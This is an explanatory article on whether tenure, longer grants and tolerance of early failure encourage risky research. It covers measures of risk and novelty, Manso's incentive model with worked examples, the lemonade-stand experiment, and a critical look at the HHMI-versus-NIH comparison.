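# Tenure, flexible funding and risky research

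## Academic jobs, research grants and measures of risk

Scientists who try something untested often fail, and they may then lose their job or miss out on their next grant. Economists and others who study science have asked whether secure jobs and flexible funding lead researchers to take more risks. The answer matters to universities, which decide how many permanent posts to offer, and to governments and charities, which decide how long grants last and how closely researchers must keep to their original plans. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where academic careers depend heavily on competitive research grants and on tenure, a permanent post from which a university can dismiss a professor only for a few specific reasons.

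### What tenure secures

A new professor in the US tenure system starts on the tenure track, a probationary period after which the university either grants tenure or ends the appointment. Economists call this an "up-or-out" contract. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on the standard terms in the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. It limits probation to seven years in most cases and requires a year's notice for anyone the university will not keep. After probation, a professor can lose the post only for adequate cause, on retirement for age, or in a genuine financial emergency.

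The Statement gives two reasons for tenure: freedom in teaching, research and public life, and enough economic security to attract able people. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, note that tenure was meant to shield academics from ideological and political influence, not from the pressure of scientific competition. Encouraging bold experiments was not among these purposes, so any effect tenure has on risk-taking is a by-product.

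Tenure guarantees mainly a salary, often for less than the full year. A commenter on *Academic tenure* (2026), a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, put the usual figure at nine or ten months. Tenure does not guarantee money for laboratory costs or assistants' wages. Azoulay and Li point out in *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) that some universities give new professors a generous start-up package, but most can do little for a researcher who has no outside grants. A tenured cell biologist who loses every grant keeps an office and a salary but has no way to run experiments, whereas a tenured mathematician can carry on working.

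Even a tenured scientist's salary can be uncertain. Between 2016 and 2019, Tufts University introduced policies requiring some tenured medical scientists to cover half their pay from outside funding. Those who fell short lost pay, full-time status and laboratory space, according to Justia's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Wortis v. Trustees of Tufts College*. In 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts held that tenure did not protect their laboratory space, but left open whether it protected their pay (Fuller and Ranieri, 2024, *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Considers Whether University Is Prohibited from Reducing Compensation*).

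Researchers call a salary that depends on repeatedly winning grants "soft money". It benefits employers, who can let the post lapse when the grant runs out and hire someone else. Medical schools have long had little "hard" money to offer instead. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), hard money from state and local support, tuition and endowments made up 14.7% of their revenue in 2008. Yongli Zhang, a cell biologist at Yale's medical school, estimated in Yale Daily News' *At med school, grants provide uncertain salary* (2015) that 70% of his salary came from federal grants. His colleague Douglas Brash said that faculty often shaped their proposals around conservative questions, "just confirming things we already know." Two professors at one school are weak evidence about science as a whole, but their accounts show why a study that treats every tenured professor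 as secure will misclassify some of them.

Secure posts also make up a smaller share of academic jobs than they used to. About 32% of US faculty outside medicine held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in 2023, down from 53% in 1987 (Colby 2025, *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education, Fall 2023*). Most of the recent change comes from growth in other kinds of job. Between 2002 and 2023, the number of full-time tenured posts rose by about 6% and tenure-track posts fell by about 7%, while full-time posts outside the tenure system grew by 65%. In the basic-science departments of medical schools, the share of full-time PhD faculty with tenure or on the tenure track fell from 78% in 1982 to 64% in 2022, according to AAMC's *Tenure is declining in U.S. medical schools. Could this threaten academic freedom?* Scientists also get tenure at a later age than they used to, particularly in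 biomedicine, and more universities now periodically review tenured professors and can dismiss those who underperform.

### What "freedom" can mean

A grant pays for research before its results are known. The funder cannot ask for the money back if the work fails and, unlike in a research contract, does not specify the result it wants. Grant terms vary widely. A project grant supports a specific piece of research for a fixed term. The standard example is the R01 of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which scientists must compete to renew. Person-based funding goes to a researcher, who may change projects without asking the funder.

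People who want to give scientists more freedom may have in mind a secure job, a long grant, the right to change projects, or leniency after failure. Scientists often have some of these without the others. A tenured professor whose research is funded by three-year project grants has a secure job but perhaps none of the others, while a researcher on a seven-year fellowship with no post to follow it has long-term funding but no job security.

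Complaints about short grants are as old as the modern project grant. In a 1937 memorandum that Azoulay and Li cite, Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote that short-term funding "makes a mockery of long-term planning". But a longer grant only delays the evaluation. If the funder then counts papers strictly, a scientist whose main idea failed in the second year still has reason to squeeze a publication out of it, even when it would be better to drop it. A lenient funder changes the evaluation itself by renewing the grants of scientists whose first attempts failed, provided that the attempts were sensible.

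The right to change projects matters most when a plan goes wrong partway through. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, describe IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole that detects neutrinos, nearly massless particles from space, by the faint light they produce in deep ice. The first proposal assumed that the ice would be clear of bubbles at about 500 metres. This was wrong by a kilometre, and the team put early instruments in ice too cloudy for detecting neutrinos. A funder who insisted on the original plan would have recorded a failure, but the team realised that the same instruments made an excellent detector of exploding stars and began a second line of research.

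Funders seldom vary one of these terms while keeping the others the same. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that funds individual biomedical scientists rather than specific projects, differs from the NIH on several terms, so a simple comparison of their grantees cannot show which one made the difference.

### Risk and novelty

The research literature distinguishes risk from novelty, though everyday talk about science often treats them as nearly the same. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) defines risk as uncertainty about whether a project will succeed and, drawing on Franzoni and Stephan, separates four sources of it. Scientific risk is the chance that the effect does not exist. Execution risk is the chance that the team cannot carry out its planned experiments. Competitive risk is the chance that a rival publishes first.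 Career risk remains even when the work succeeds, because colleagues may dislike or ignore the result.

A project can carry a lot of one kind of risk and little of another. In the late 1970s, laboratories racing to make human insulin in bacteria faced little scientific risk, because they knew the basic gene-splicing technique worked, but they faced serious practical obstacles and fierce competition. Early work on using the immune system against cancer faced less competition but great doubt about whether it could work at all. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to wash their hands, faced hardly any technical risk but a large risk to his career.

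Franzoni and Stephan's own breakdown is slightly different. They ask what a project might find, how likely it is to find it, and how much the finding would be worth. The probability of success depends on whether the method works and whether the thing sought occurs in nature often enough to be observed. The second condition does not apply to purely theoretical research, which can still fail because the method does not work or because nobody can tell what the result is worth.

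Novelty is how far a piece of work departs from earlier science or from its author's own earlier work. Plenty of novel work is fairly safe. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they took a real career risk, because most specialists disbelieved them. But the execution risk was small because the test was quick and direct. Marshall swallowed the bacterium himself to show that it caused gastritis.

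Old lines of research can also be risky. Franzoni (2023), in *Funding risky research*, argues that many are risky because they have already failed many times. James Allison, for example, spent years on a molecule that restrains the immune system, convinced that blocking it would help the body attack tumours. By the 2000s other immune treatments had disappointed, clinicians were sceptical and drug companies had lost interest. Continuing with the same idea was risky, but it led to a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2011 and to a share of a Nobel Prize in 2018.

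Azoulay and Greenblatt, drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton, note that universities reward originality when they hire and promote, so scientists who never do anything new also put their careers at risk. Cautious researchers and funders therefore have good reason to look for work that appears innovative and is almost sure to succeed.

### How researchers measure risk and novelty

Nobody can observe how risky a project seemed to a scientist at the start, so studies infer it afterwards from publications. Each method of doing so misses something different.

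**Hits and flops.** If risky projects either succeed greatly or fail, a risk-taker's papers should vary widely in how many citations (references from later papers) they receive. Suppose one grant yields three papers that rank at the 97th, 50th and 8th percentiles for their year, and another yields papers at the 60th, 52nd and 45th. Both average about 52, but the gap between best and worst is 89 points for the first grant and 15 for the second. Azoulay and Greenblatt use that gap as one of their measures. Other studies count papers above or below a fixed line. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines a hit as a paper in the top 5% for its subfield and year. The main weakness of these measures is that failed projects tend to go unpublished, so the flops in the data are mostly projects that worked well enough to publish. A laboratory that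 publishes more papers will also tend to show a wider gap, even if all its projects are equally safe. And a high count of hits alone could reflect quality rather than risk.

**Age of keywords.** Professional indexers at the US National Library of Medicine tag biomedical papers with terms from a fixed list, about twelve to a paper. The age of these terms is used to date the paper's ideas, so a 2010 paper whose terms first appeared in 2005 is counted as using five-year-old ideas. A variant measures the share of pairs of terms that are new. Twelve terms make 66 pairs, so if six of them first occurred together within the past three years, the paper scores about 9%. Both methods measure novelty, and a scientist who joins a fashionable new field will score well while taking little scientific risk. An idea that is truly new may also not have a keyword yet. Boudreau and colleagues, whose work Franzoni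 and Veugelers review, dealt with this delay in their study of grant proposals by looking for subjects that were added to the list only later.

**Atypical combinations** measures a paper's novelty from its reference list. A paper that cites 20 journals contains 190 pairs of journals, and authors may cite each pair together more or less often than chance would predict. For example, they often cite a genetics journal with a cell biology journal, but rarely with one on medieval law. Tripodi and colleagues rank a paper's pairs from rarest to most common and call the paper novel if the pair a tenth of the way along (about the 19th of 190) occurs less often than expected. The method misses new ideas in papers with conventional references, such as a surprising proof that cites only the usual mathematics journals. An author can also raise the score by citing distant work that played no part in the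 research.

Measures of **change of topic** compare scientists' work with their own earlier work. Tripodi and colleagues link two papers by the same professor when they share references, and treat each tightly linked cluster as a topic. If a chemist writes eight papers on catalysts that draw on one body of literature and then three on batteries that draw on another, the batteries count as a new topic. Azoulay and Greenblatt instead measure what they call pivoting, the share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. A topic that is new to the chemist may already be familiar to other scientists. By this measure, Allison's persistence would also have counted as playing safe.

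Azoulay and Greenblatt add a related measure, called standing out, which compares scientists with their peers. It is the share of a grant's keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same review committee that year. If one immunologist among a hundred studies bats, that work will stand out. The score cannot show whether the others avoided the subject because it could hurt their careers or because it was dull.

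**Disruption.** A paper is disruptive if later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. In the common form of the index, one counts the later papers that cite only the paper in question (*i*), those that cite it together with its sources (*j*), and those that cite only its sources (*k*):

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

With eight, two and ten papers respectively, D is 6/20, or 0.3. The scale runs from −1, where everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, where everyone cites the paper without them. The index depends on how other people received the work, which takes years to settle. It has no value for a paper that nobody cites, and it does not record bold attempts that failed.

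Newer methods search a paper's text for words or phrases that no earlier paper used. Franzoni and Veugelers report that such measures identify Nobel Prize-winning papers better than older citation-based measures. That is a good test of whether a method can find important new ideas, but because all the prize-winning papers succeeded, it is a poor test of whether the method can detect risk.

Papers that cite a pair of journals together for the first time in the literature are more likely than other papers to end up either highly cited or hardly cited, so novelty and risk overlap to some degree. But when Azoulay and Greenblatt computed measures of both for 103,164 cycles of NIH grants, the correlations were fairly low. The NIH renewed grants with riskier records less often and grants with more novel records more often, and the two differences were of similar size. A researcher who had used novelty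 as a stand-in for risk would therefore have concluded that the NIH rewards risk-taking. Azoulay and Greenblatt present these results only as associations.

### Selection and treatment

The members of a running club are faster than their neighbours, partly because fast runners join clubs (a selection effect) and perhaps partly because the club's training makes people faster (a treatment effect). Comparing the members' times with the neighbours' gives only the sum of the two effects. If a club had too few places and chose its members by lot, one could separate the effects by comparing the people who got in with those who did not.

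Grants and posts raise the same difficulty, because funders and universities try hard to pick unusual people. A scientist who wins a grant and publishes ten papers in two years might have published nine without it. Azoulay and Li therefore urge funders to compare the scientists they support with similar scientists they do not support. Instead of using a lottery, researchers often follow winners and losers over time to see whether the winners changed more.

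Veugelers, Wang and Stephan did this for the European Research Council, which the European Union set up to fund high-risk work. According to Franzoni and Veugelers's summary, the selection effect was negative, meaning that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win. There was no treatment effect among senior scientists and a positive one among junior scientists. However, part of that positive effect came from junior applicants who lost and then cut back on novel work, probably to prepare a safer application for the next round.

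The problem is harder still with tenure, because universities do not award it at random. Tripodi and colleagues compare the same professors before and after the tenure decision, which removes fixed differences between people but not the effects of other mid-career changes. They warn that those who enter the US tenure track are already a selected group. Their main sample is even narrower because it includes only professors who won tenure. Nobody knows what those denied tenure would have done with the same security.

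## Why tolerance of early failure should encourage exploration

The best-known reason to expect secure or lenient terms to change scientists' behaviour comes from Manso's theory of employment contracts in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). He asked how an employer should pay people to try new things when most new things fail. Ordinary performance pay, under which people earn more if they succeed and may lose their jobs if they fail, encourages hard work on familiar tasks, but Manso showed that it can also discourage people from trying unfamiliar ones. He wrote mainly about company managers but also applied the result to research departments and tenure.

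### Manso's model

The model has two periods, and the work in each ends in success or failure. In each period, a worker can use a known method (exploitation), try a new one (exploration), or make little effort (shirking). Only the known method has a known success rate. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the known one.

The reason to explore is to learn something useful for the second period. A worker who succeeds with the new method can use it again, and one who fails can go back to the known method. Exploring can therefore be the better plan even though the first attempt will probably fail. What the worker learns is worth more if more periods remain or if colleagues can use it too.

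The employer sees the results but not which method the worker used or whether the worker made an effort. Both methods take effort, while shirking takes none and succeeds least often. Before work begins, the employer promises a payment for each possible sequence of results, such as a failure followed by a success. Manso worked out the cheapest set of payments that would make exploring the worker's best choice.

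### A worked example

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is 0.36. Leave effort aside for now and assume that a researcher wants as many successes as possible.

A researcher who plays safe expects half a success in each period, or 1.00 in total. One who explores has a 0.36 chance of success in the first period. If the method works, it will work again in the second. If it does not, the researcher falls back on the known method. When the funder forgives the early failure, the expected number of successes is

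0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.04

Now suppose that a failure in the first period ends the funding. Exploring gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 successes, because a researcher who fails can no longer fall back on the safe option in the second period. Playing safe gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the researcher who would have explored under the lenient funder now does better by playing safe.

If *q* is the probability that the new method works, exploring under the lenient funder gives 0.5 + 1.5*q* successes, which is more than 1.00 when *q* is above 1/3. Under the strict funder it gives 2*q*, which is more than 0.75 when *q* is above 3/8. Leniency therefore changes the choice only for borderline projects, where *q* is between 1/3 and 3/8. Under either funder, researchers will try ideas more promising than these and reject less promising ones.

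This range is only about four percentage points wide, partly because the strict funder also cuts off half of the researchers who play safe. In practice, a conventional study may produce a respectable paper even when its results disappoint. If the funder renews everyone who uses the known method and drops only those whose new method fails, playing safe is worth 1.00 again, and exploring is the better choice only when *q* is above 1/2. A longer career widens the range further. With ten periods instead of two, a researcher whose failures are forgiven should try the new method whenever *q* is above 1/11, while one who would lose all funding after a failed exploration should still try it only when *q* is above 1/2.

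### What the contract has to do

In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that encourages exploration pays nothing for success in the first period. The known method is more likely to succeed early than a new one, so an early bonus would encourage people to stick with it. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, although each has one success.

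For some long shots, the employer should even pay a bonus for early failure, because failure is a sign that the worker tried something new. In the worked example, though, two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration than an early failure, so any extra bonus should reward them. An explorer is 1.44 times as likely as someone playing safe to succeed twice (0.36 against 0.25) and 1.28 times as likely to fail early (0.64 against 0.5).

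Tolerating early failure does not by itself give researchers a reason to make an effort. A researcher who receives the same pay whatever happens can shirk instead of exploring, and a bonus for failure makes this worse because shirking is the surest way to fail. Promising a reward for later success makes it worthwhile to look for a better method early on.

The employer must commit to this reward in advance. Manso proved that a series of one-period contracts always costs more than one long contract when the aim is exploration. When exploring takes enough extra effort, short contracts cannot get workers to explore at all. Paying for success in the first period leads workers to choose the known method, and paying for failure leads them to shirk. Short contracts work well for exploitation, which suggests that short grants with strict renewal suit research that uses established methods.

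Workers may also doubt a promise of tolerance. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would stop them.

**Explorers need timely feedback.** Of the explorer's 1.04 expected successes, 0.32 come from returning to the known method after a failure. Researchers who do not find out in time that the new method has failed cannot switch back in response. They can use the new method in both periods, for 0.72 expected successes, or plan from the start to use it only in the first, for 0.86. Both are worse than using the known method throughout. An employer who can judge early results better than the worker must therefore share that judgement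 without punishing the worker for bad news.

Feedback is of little use to researchers who can't change their original plan. In the example, if a grant tolerates failure but researchers can't change their method, exploring is worthwhile only when *q* is above 1/2. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested the theory by comparing HHMI investigators with NIH grantees. They describe HHMI funding as tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and giving researchers great freedom to experiment, whereas NIH grants came with pre-defined deliverables.

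The table gives the expected successes under each set of terms when *q* is 0.36.

| Terms | Exploring | Playing safe | Exploring pays when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure forgiven, free to switch | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1/3 |
| Failure ends the funding | 0.72 | 0.75 | 3/8 |
| Failure forgiven, no switching | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| Free to switch, only second-period successes count | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 |

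The last row shows that a contract can also encourage too much exploration. If early results do not count, a researcher loses nothing by trying a method with a 5% chance of working, even though this reduces total expected successes from 1.00 to about 0.58. The effort of exploring will discourage some of these attempts, but not necessarily all.

### Tenure as a contract

Manso gives tenure as an example of a long-term commitment that encourages exploration. He argues that researchers who know they will keep their jobs are willing to try directions that will probably fail but might lead to a breakthrough.

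In his model, job security does not always encourage exploration, because the threat of dismissal discourages shirking as well as exploration. When exploring takes much more effort than using the known method, people are mainly tempted to stick with that method, so the employer should promise to keep them after a failure, even if it would later prefer to let them go. But if exploring takes little extra effort, perhaps because people enjoy it, they are mainly tempted to shirk, and the threat of dismissal makes it cheaper to get them to explore.

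Tenure protects professors from the consequences of failure more reliably than it rewards late success. A tenured professor with a guaranteed salary keeps it when a project fails, but tenure itself does not raise that salary when a project succeeds. The reward for success has to come from promotions, pay rises, prizes or the respect of colleagues. For a professor who cares little about these, or has no realistic chance of them, tenure is close to a fixed wage. Some professors may work less hard as a result, but how many do is an empirical question.

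The years before tenure fit the theory less well because a permanent post is a large reward for early success, which Manso's contract avoids. A probation of up to seven years may give a researcher time to try a quick experiment, fail and recover, but it may be too short to recover if an idea takes five years to test and fails.

### When output is hard to measure

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, gave a different reason for tolerating failure. Innovative projects are risky, unpredictable, long, labour-intensive and hard to compare with one another. Their results therefore depend heavily on luck and are a poor guide to how well someone worked. If pay depends on those results, people bear a lot of risk they cannot control. In his simplest model, the best share of output to pay a worker is

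share = 1 / (1 + *rkσ*²)

where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes a burden, and *σ*² is the variance due to luck. If *r* and *k* are both 1, a variance of 1 gives a share of one half and a variance of 9 gives one tenth.

Weaker rewards for results also give workers less reason to work hard, so Holmström argues that the employer must watch the work itself more closely. In science, reviewers might read a failed project carefully to judge whether it was a sensible attempt. In Manso's theory too, if the employer has some evidence of what the worker did, the best contract rewards that as well as the results.

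Holmström also concludes that an employer who cannot measure results well should restrict people's other activities, because the more other things they can do with their time, the more it costs to keep them working on a particular task. This is harder to reconcile with scientific freedom. A funder could limit consulting while leaving the choice of experiments to the scientist. But unless the funder understands the research, it will struggle to tell whether a scientist changed projects for a good reason or lost interest.

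Holmström's argument about luck points towards fairly flat pay throughout, and Manso's towards flat pay early on and strong rewards later. A laboratory experiment compared both arrangements against ordinary performance pay.

### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, asked people to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose the location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content, then saw their profit and a hint from customers. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said the manager had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe. Participants could fine-tune the manager's recipe or risk lower profits while they looked for something better.

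Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to three pay schemes. Fifty-one received a fixed wage of 50 francs (50 US cents) per period. Another 46 received half of their profits from all 20 periods. The remaining 47 had an "exploration contract", which paid nothing for the first ten periods and half of their profits from the last ten.

| | Fixed wage | Performance pay | Exploration contract |
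|---|---|---|---|
| Choices outside the business district, first ten periods | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Participants at the school in the last period | 60% | 40% | over 80% |
| Average profit per period, in francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Average time per decision, in seconds | 24 | 30 | 31 |

People on performance pay worked about as hard as those on the exploration contract but spent more of their effort on the old recipe. People on a fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they searched less carefully. Only 55% kept good records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. This supports Manso's claim that tolerating early failure works better when later success is rewarded. But people on the fixed wage still explored, and many kept careful records even though their pay did not depend on the result.

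The exploration contract might have worked because people took it as a hint that there was something to find. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the exploration and performance-pay contracts and had them roll a die to decide which one they received. The gap remained, with 69% of those on the exploration contract ending at the school, compared with 39% of those on performance pay.

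Two further groups had the exploration contract, but their game ended if they earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. Among the 71 people who faced only this threat, the share of choices outside the business district in those periods fell to 47%. In the other group, of 78 people, a payment of 250 francs to anyone cut off raised the share to 59%. Among those who were not cut off, 45% of the first group and 65% of the second ended at the school. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at location choices after ten periods, the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the threat reduced exploration is therefore stronger than the evidence that compensation restored it.

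A second game, with 30 players, was close to the worked example. One mountain yielded gold half the time, while the other either always yielded gold or never did. When the chance that the second mountain held gold was 35%, 24 players tried it first under the exploration contract, which counted only the second period towards their pay, compared with nine under performance pay, which counted both. With a fixed wage, 25 chose to stay at home. The exploration contract also left the employer with more gold, an average of 91 units against 87 under performance pay. When the chance was only 5%, however, it left the employer with less, 59 units against 76, mainly because many players did no work in the unpaid first period.

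Random assignment is the experiment's great strength because it rules out the selection effects that complicate comparisons of real grants. But the game differs greatly from a research career. A session lasted about an hour and participants earned $24 on average, so a failed attempt cost them little. They had 20 quick tries with clear feedback, whereas a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was wrong. The reward for late success was also certain and exactly defined, while a scientist's reward depends on how reviewers and colleagues later judge the work.

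Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc limit at a level people could reach without exploring, so caution was a dependable way to avoid an early end. They acknowledge that the result depends on this choice. In a field where most applicants lose their funding whatever they propose, the same threat would give researchers less reason to choose safe projects.

The findings may also not hold with other participants. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other universities registered a study, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, to repeat the comparison of the three main pay schemes between March 2025 and April 2026.

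## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. The third was gene targeting, changing one chosen gene in a living cell. Capecchi planned to put an altered copy of a gene into mammalian cells and let the cells' own machinery swap it for the original. In *Mario R. Capecchi*, an interview for the Nobel Prize website, he recalled that the NIH refused this part of the grant "mainly because they didn't think it was possible". It seemed far too unlikely that the new DNA would meet the matching gene among all the others in the cell.

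Capecchi put most of his effort into the third project anyway. He would probably have lost his NIH funding if he had had no results when the grant came up for renewal. But the method worked, and when he reapplied in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41*. He shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007. By then he was an HHMI investigator, and HHMI (2007) announced the prize as one of its own.

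Azoulay and colleagues begin their comparison of HHMI and NIH funding with this story. It illustrates their concern well, but it also shows that an NIH grant could pay for a risky project its reviewers had advised against. Capecchi could ignore the reviewers for four years and risked losing his funding only at renewal. His case is also famous because he succeeded. Scientists who took similar risks and lost their grants are much harder to find, so learning whether the terms of an award affect how often scientists take risks requires comparing many of them.

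### The terms of the two awards

HHMI employs its investigators and pays their salaries and research budgets, but they keep their laboratories and academic posts at their universities. The table shows how the award differed from an R01 for scientists appointed in the early 1990s, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Five years | Typically three years |
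| First review | Lenient | As strict as later ones |
| After a failed review | Two years of wind-down funding | Funding stops |
| Feedback | From leading scientists in the field | Some, as part of the renewal process |
| Changing projects | The investigator decides | The grant is for the proposed project |

The three-year figure for R01s is open to question. A critique of the study on the science blog Nintil points out that fewer than 10% of R01s run for three years or less and that five years is now normal. Azoulay and colleagues pooled grants from 1960 to 2002, so their figure reflects older practice. The closer R01 terms were to five years in the 1990s, the less term length can explain any difference between the two groups.

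HHMI and the NIH differed more in how often they renewed funding at the end of a term. By Nintil's figures, HHMI renews over 80% of its investigators and supports them for a median of 16 years, while an NIH R01 grant's chance of renewal starts at about 30%.

In practice the two awards also overlap. R01 applicants have often already done part of the proposed work to support their applications, and they spend some of the grant on other things. HHMI investigators still apply for NIH grants because the HHMI award does not cover every expense. Feng Zhang, an HHMI investigator since 2018, received R01s in 2019 and 2020 and another large NIH award. The study therefore compares scientists who had HHMI money, and often NIH money too, with scientists who depended on the NIH.

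### Was the first review really lenient?

Azoulay told MIT News in 2009 that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." HHMI investigators seemed to believe this. They described their first review as rather lax and said reviewers cared more about whether they had started new and uncertain projects than about their achievements.

Azoulay and colleagues examined HHMI's review decisions. The institute ended the appointments of 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28.3% at the second. An investigator who faced both reviews at those rates had about a 61% chance of passing both. A scientist's achievements since appointment helped predict the result of the second review but not the first. This roughly matches Manso's theory, which recommends tolerating failure early on and rewarding success later.

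A less flattering explanation for the first review's weak link to achievement is that five years may be too soon to tell which projects have succeeded, especially if the scientist has started something new. Even reviewers who wanted to be strict would then have had little evidence to judge by. The effect on investigators may be much the same, because a slow start was unlikely to end their appointments. But about one in six did lose them, so renewal was likely but not guaranteed.

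### Building a comparison group

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair, because HHMI chose from a small elite. Universities nominated candidates for very few places. Judges then looked for signs that a candidate could run a laboratory, such as NIH grants, and for a major paper written without the candidate's former mentor.

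Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with a control group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Panels chose these prize winners much as HHMI chose its investigators, sometimes with the same panel members. Before the appointments, the two groups had used equally new keywords, and a similar range of journals had cited their work. But the investigators had by then published, on average, 31% more papers than the controls and 2.3 times as many in the top 1% by citations. Every investigator had at least one paper in the top 5%, while some controls had none.

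Azoulay and colleagues used two methods to deal with these differences. In the first, propensity weighting, they estimated each scientist's chance of becoming an investigator from characteristics such as career age, sex, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers as last author, usually the laboratory head's position in biomedical papers. Controls with a higher estimated chance counted for more in the comparison. In one common version, a control with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 1/9. They also dropped scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 controls.

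The other method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose investigators go from two top papers in the five years before appointment to five in a later five-year period, while controls go from one to two. The investigators' output has grown by a factor of 2.5 and the controls' by a factor of 2, so the estimated effect of the appointment is a 25% increase (2.5 / 2 = 1.25). This method removes the investigators' head start from the estimate, provided that both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without the appointment.

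### What changed after appointment

The weighted difference-in-differences estimates showed large increases in output, and the increases were largest for the most highly cited papers.

| Outcome after appointment | Investigators relative to controls |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | About 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | 35% more |
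| Overlap between new and earlier keywords | About 10% less |

The fourth row, the study's measure of flops, adjusts for the age of the papers, since older ones have had more time to collect citations. Azoulay and colleagues also counted papers that beat a scientist's best earlier work, and found that investigators produced more of those too.

The changes in subject matter were smaller. The investigators moved further from their previous keywords, used newer ones, and had a wider range of journals cite their work. But the evidence for newer keywords is weak, because the result was not statistically significant in the unweighted analysis and Nintil puts the difference in the other analyses at 0.027 years, about ten days. The 10% drop in overlap with earlier work is better evidence that investigators changed direction, although its size suggests that most did not abandon their fields.

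The groups began to diverge only four or five years after appointment. Such a delay is to be expected if scientists used their new freedom to start unfamiliar projects, which take time to produce results. It would also occur if they used the money to hire people and buy equipment for their existing projects, since a larger laboratory takes a few years to publish more papers.

### Were the investigators already on the way up?

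The 97% figure is one of the main pieces of evidence for "funding people, not projects", and Nintil found no published challenge to it among the more than 400 works that cited the study. But the unweighted difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted estimate is more open to bias if the groups were already on different paths. A 43% increase in papers of this quality would still be a very good result for a funder, but the size of the effect depends on how one compares the groups.

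The raw totals also suggest a smaller increase. The investigators had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the controls before appointment and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. The second ratio understates the ratio after appointment because it includes the earlier papers. If the controls wrote half of their top papers before the appointment date and half after, the ratio for the later period would be about 3.0, an increase of roughly a third. These totals would give a 97% increase only if the controls wrote about five-sixths of their top papers in the earlier period.

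Nintil's main objection is that the controls may have been less able scientists than the investigators to begin with. The most successful of the 393 controls eventually had 38 papers in the top 1%, less than twice the investigators' average. The most successful investigator had 144. If the groups were nearly equal in ability, the larger control group should include at least a few people close to the top of the investigator group. These are end-of-career totals, so the award might have caused part of the gap, but its effect would have had to be enormous to explain all of it.

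Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers measured. Their model explained about 16% of the variation in who became an investigator. Some of the rest was luck, but HHMI's judges also interviewed candidates and could ask what they planned to do next. A publication record would not have shown that a scientist was about to try something like gene targeting.

The investigators could pull ahead of the controls even if the award did nothing. Among 100 investment funds that did well over the past five years, some have skilled managers and others have been lucky, and their records look the same. Over the next five years, the skilled managers continue to do well while the lucky ones fall back towards the average. Similarly, if HHMI's judges could spot the skilled scientists and the statistical model could not, the controls with the best records would include more scientists who had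 been lucky, and their results would fall back further than the investigators'. The controls' output of top papers did fall, and Nintil notes that the study does not explain why.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups' output followed parallel trends before the appointments. This makes it unlikely that HHMI simply picked people whose output was already growing faster. Nintil, however, reads the chart for top-1% papers as showing that the investigators were already rising. Even if the earlier trends were parallel, they would not rule out luck as an explanation, because lucky and skilled scientists would look alike until the judges chose. The delay of four or five years is somewhat better evidence against luck, which should have ended sooner, although projects already under way could have sustained the controls' output for a while.

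Another reply is that scientists who already wanted to explore could not apply to HHMI themselves, because they needed one of their university's few nominations. But a university that knew what HHMI liked had good reason to nominate bold researchers, and the judges may also have recognised them before their plans appeared in print. Azoulay and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the groups' keywords had been similarly novel and the prize panels were just as capable of spotting explorers, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. HHMI now lets scientists apply directly, so the nomination argument would not work for a study of its recent investigators.

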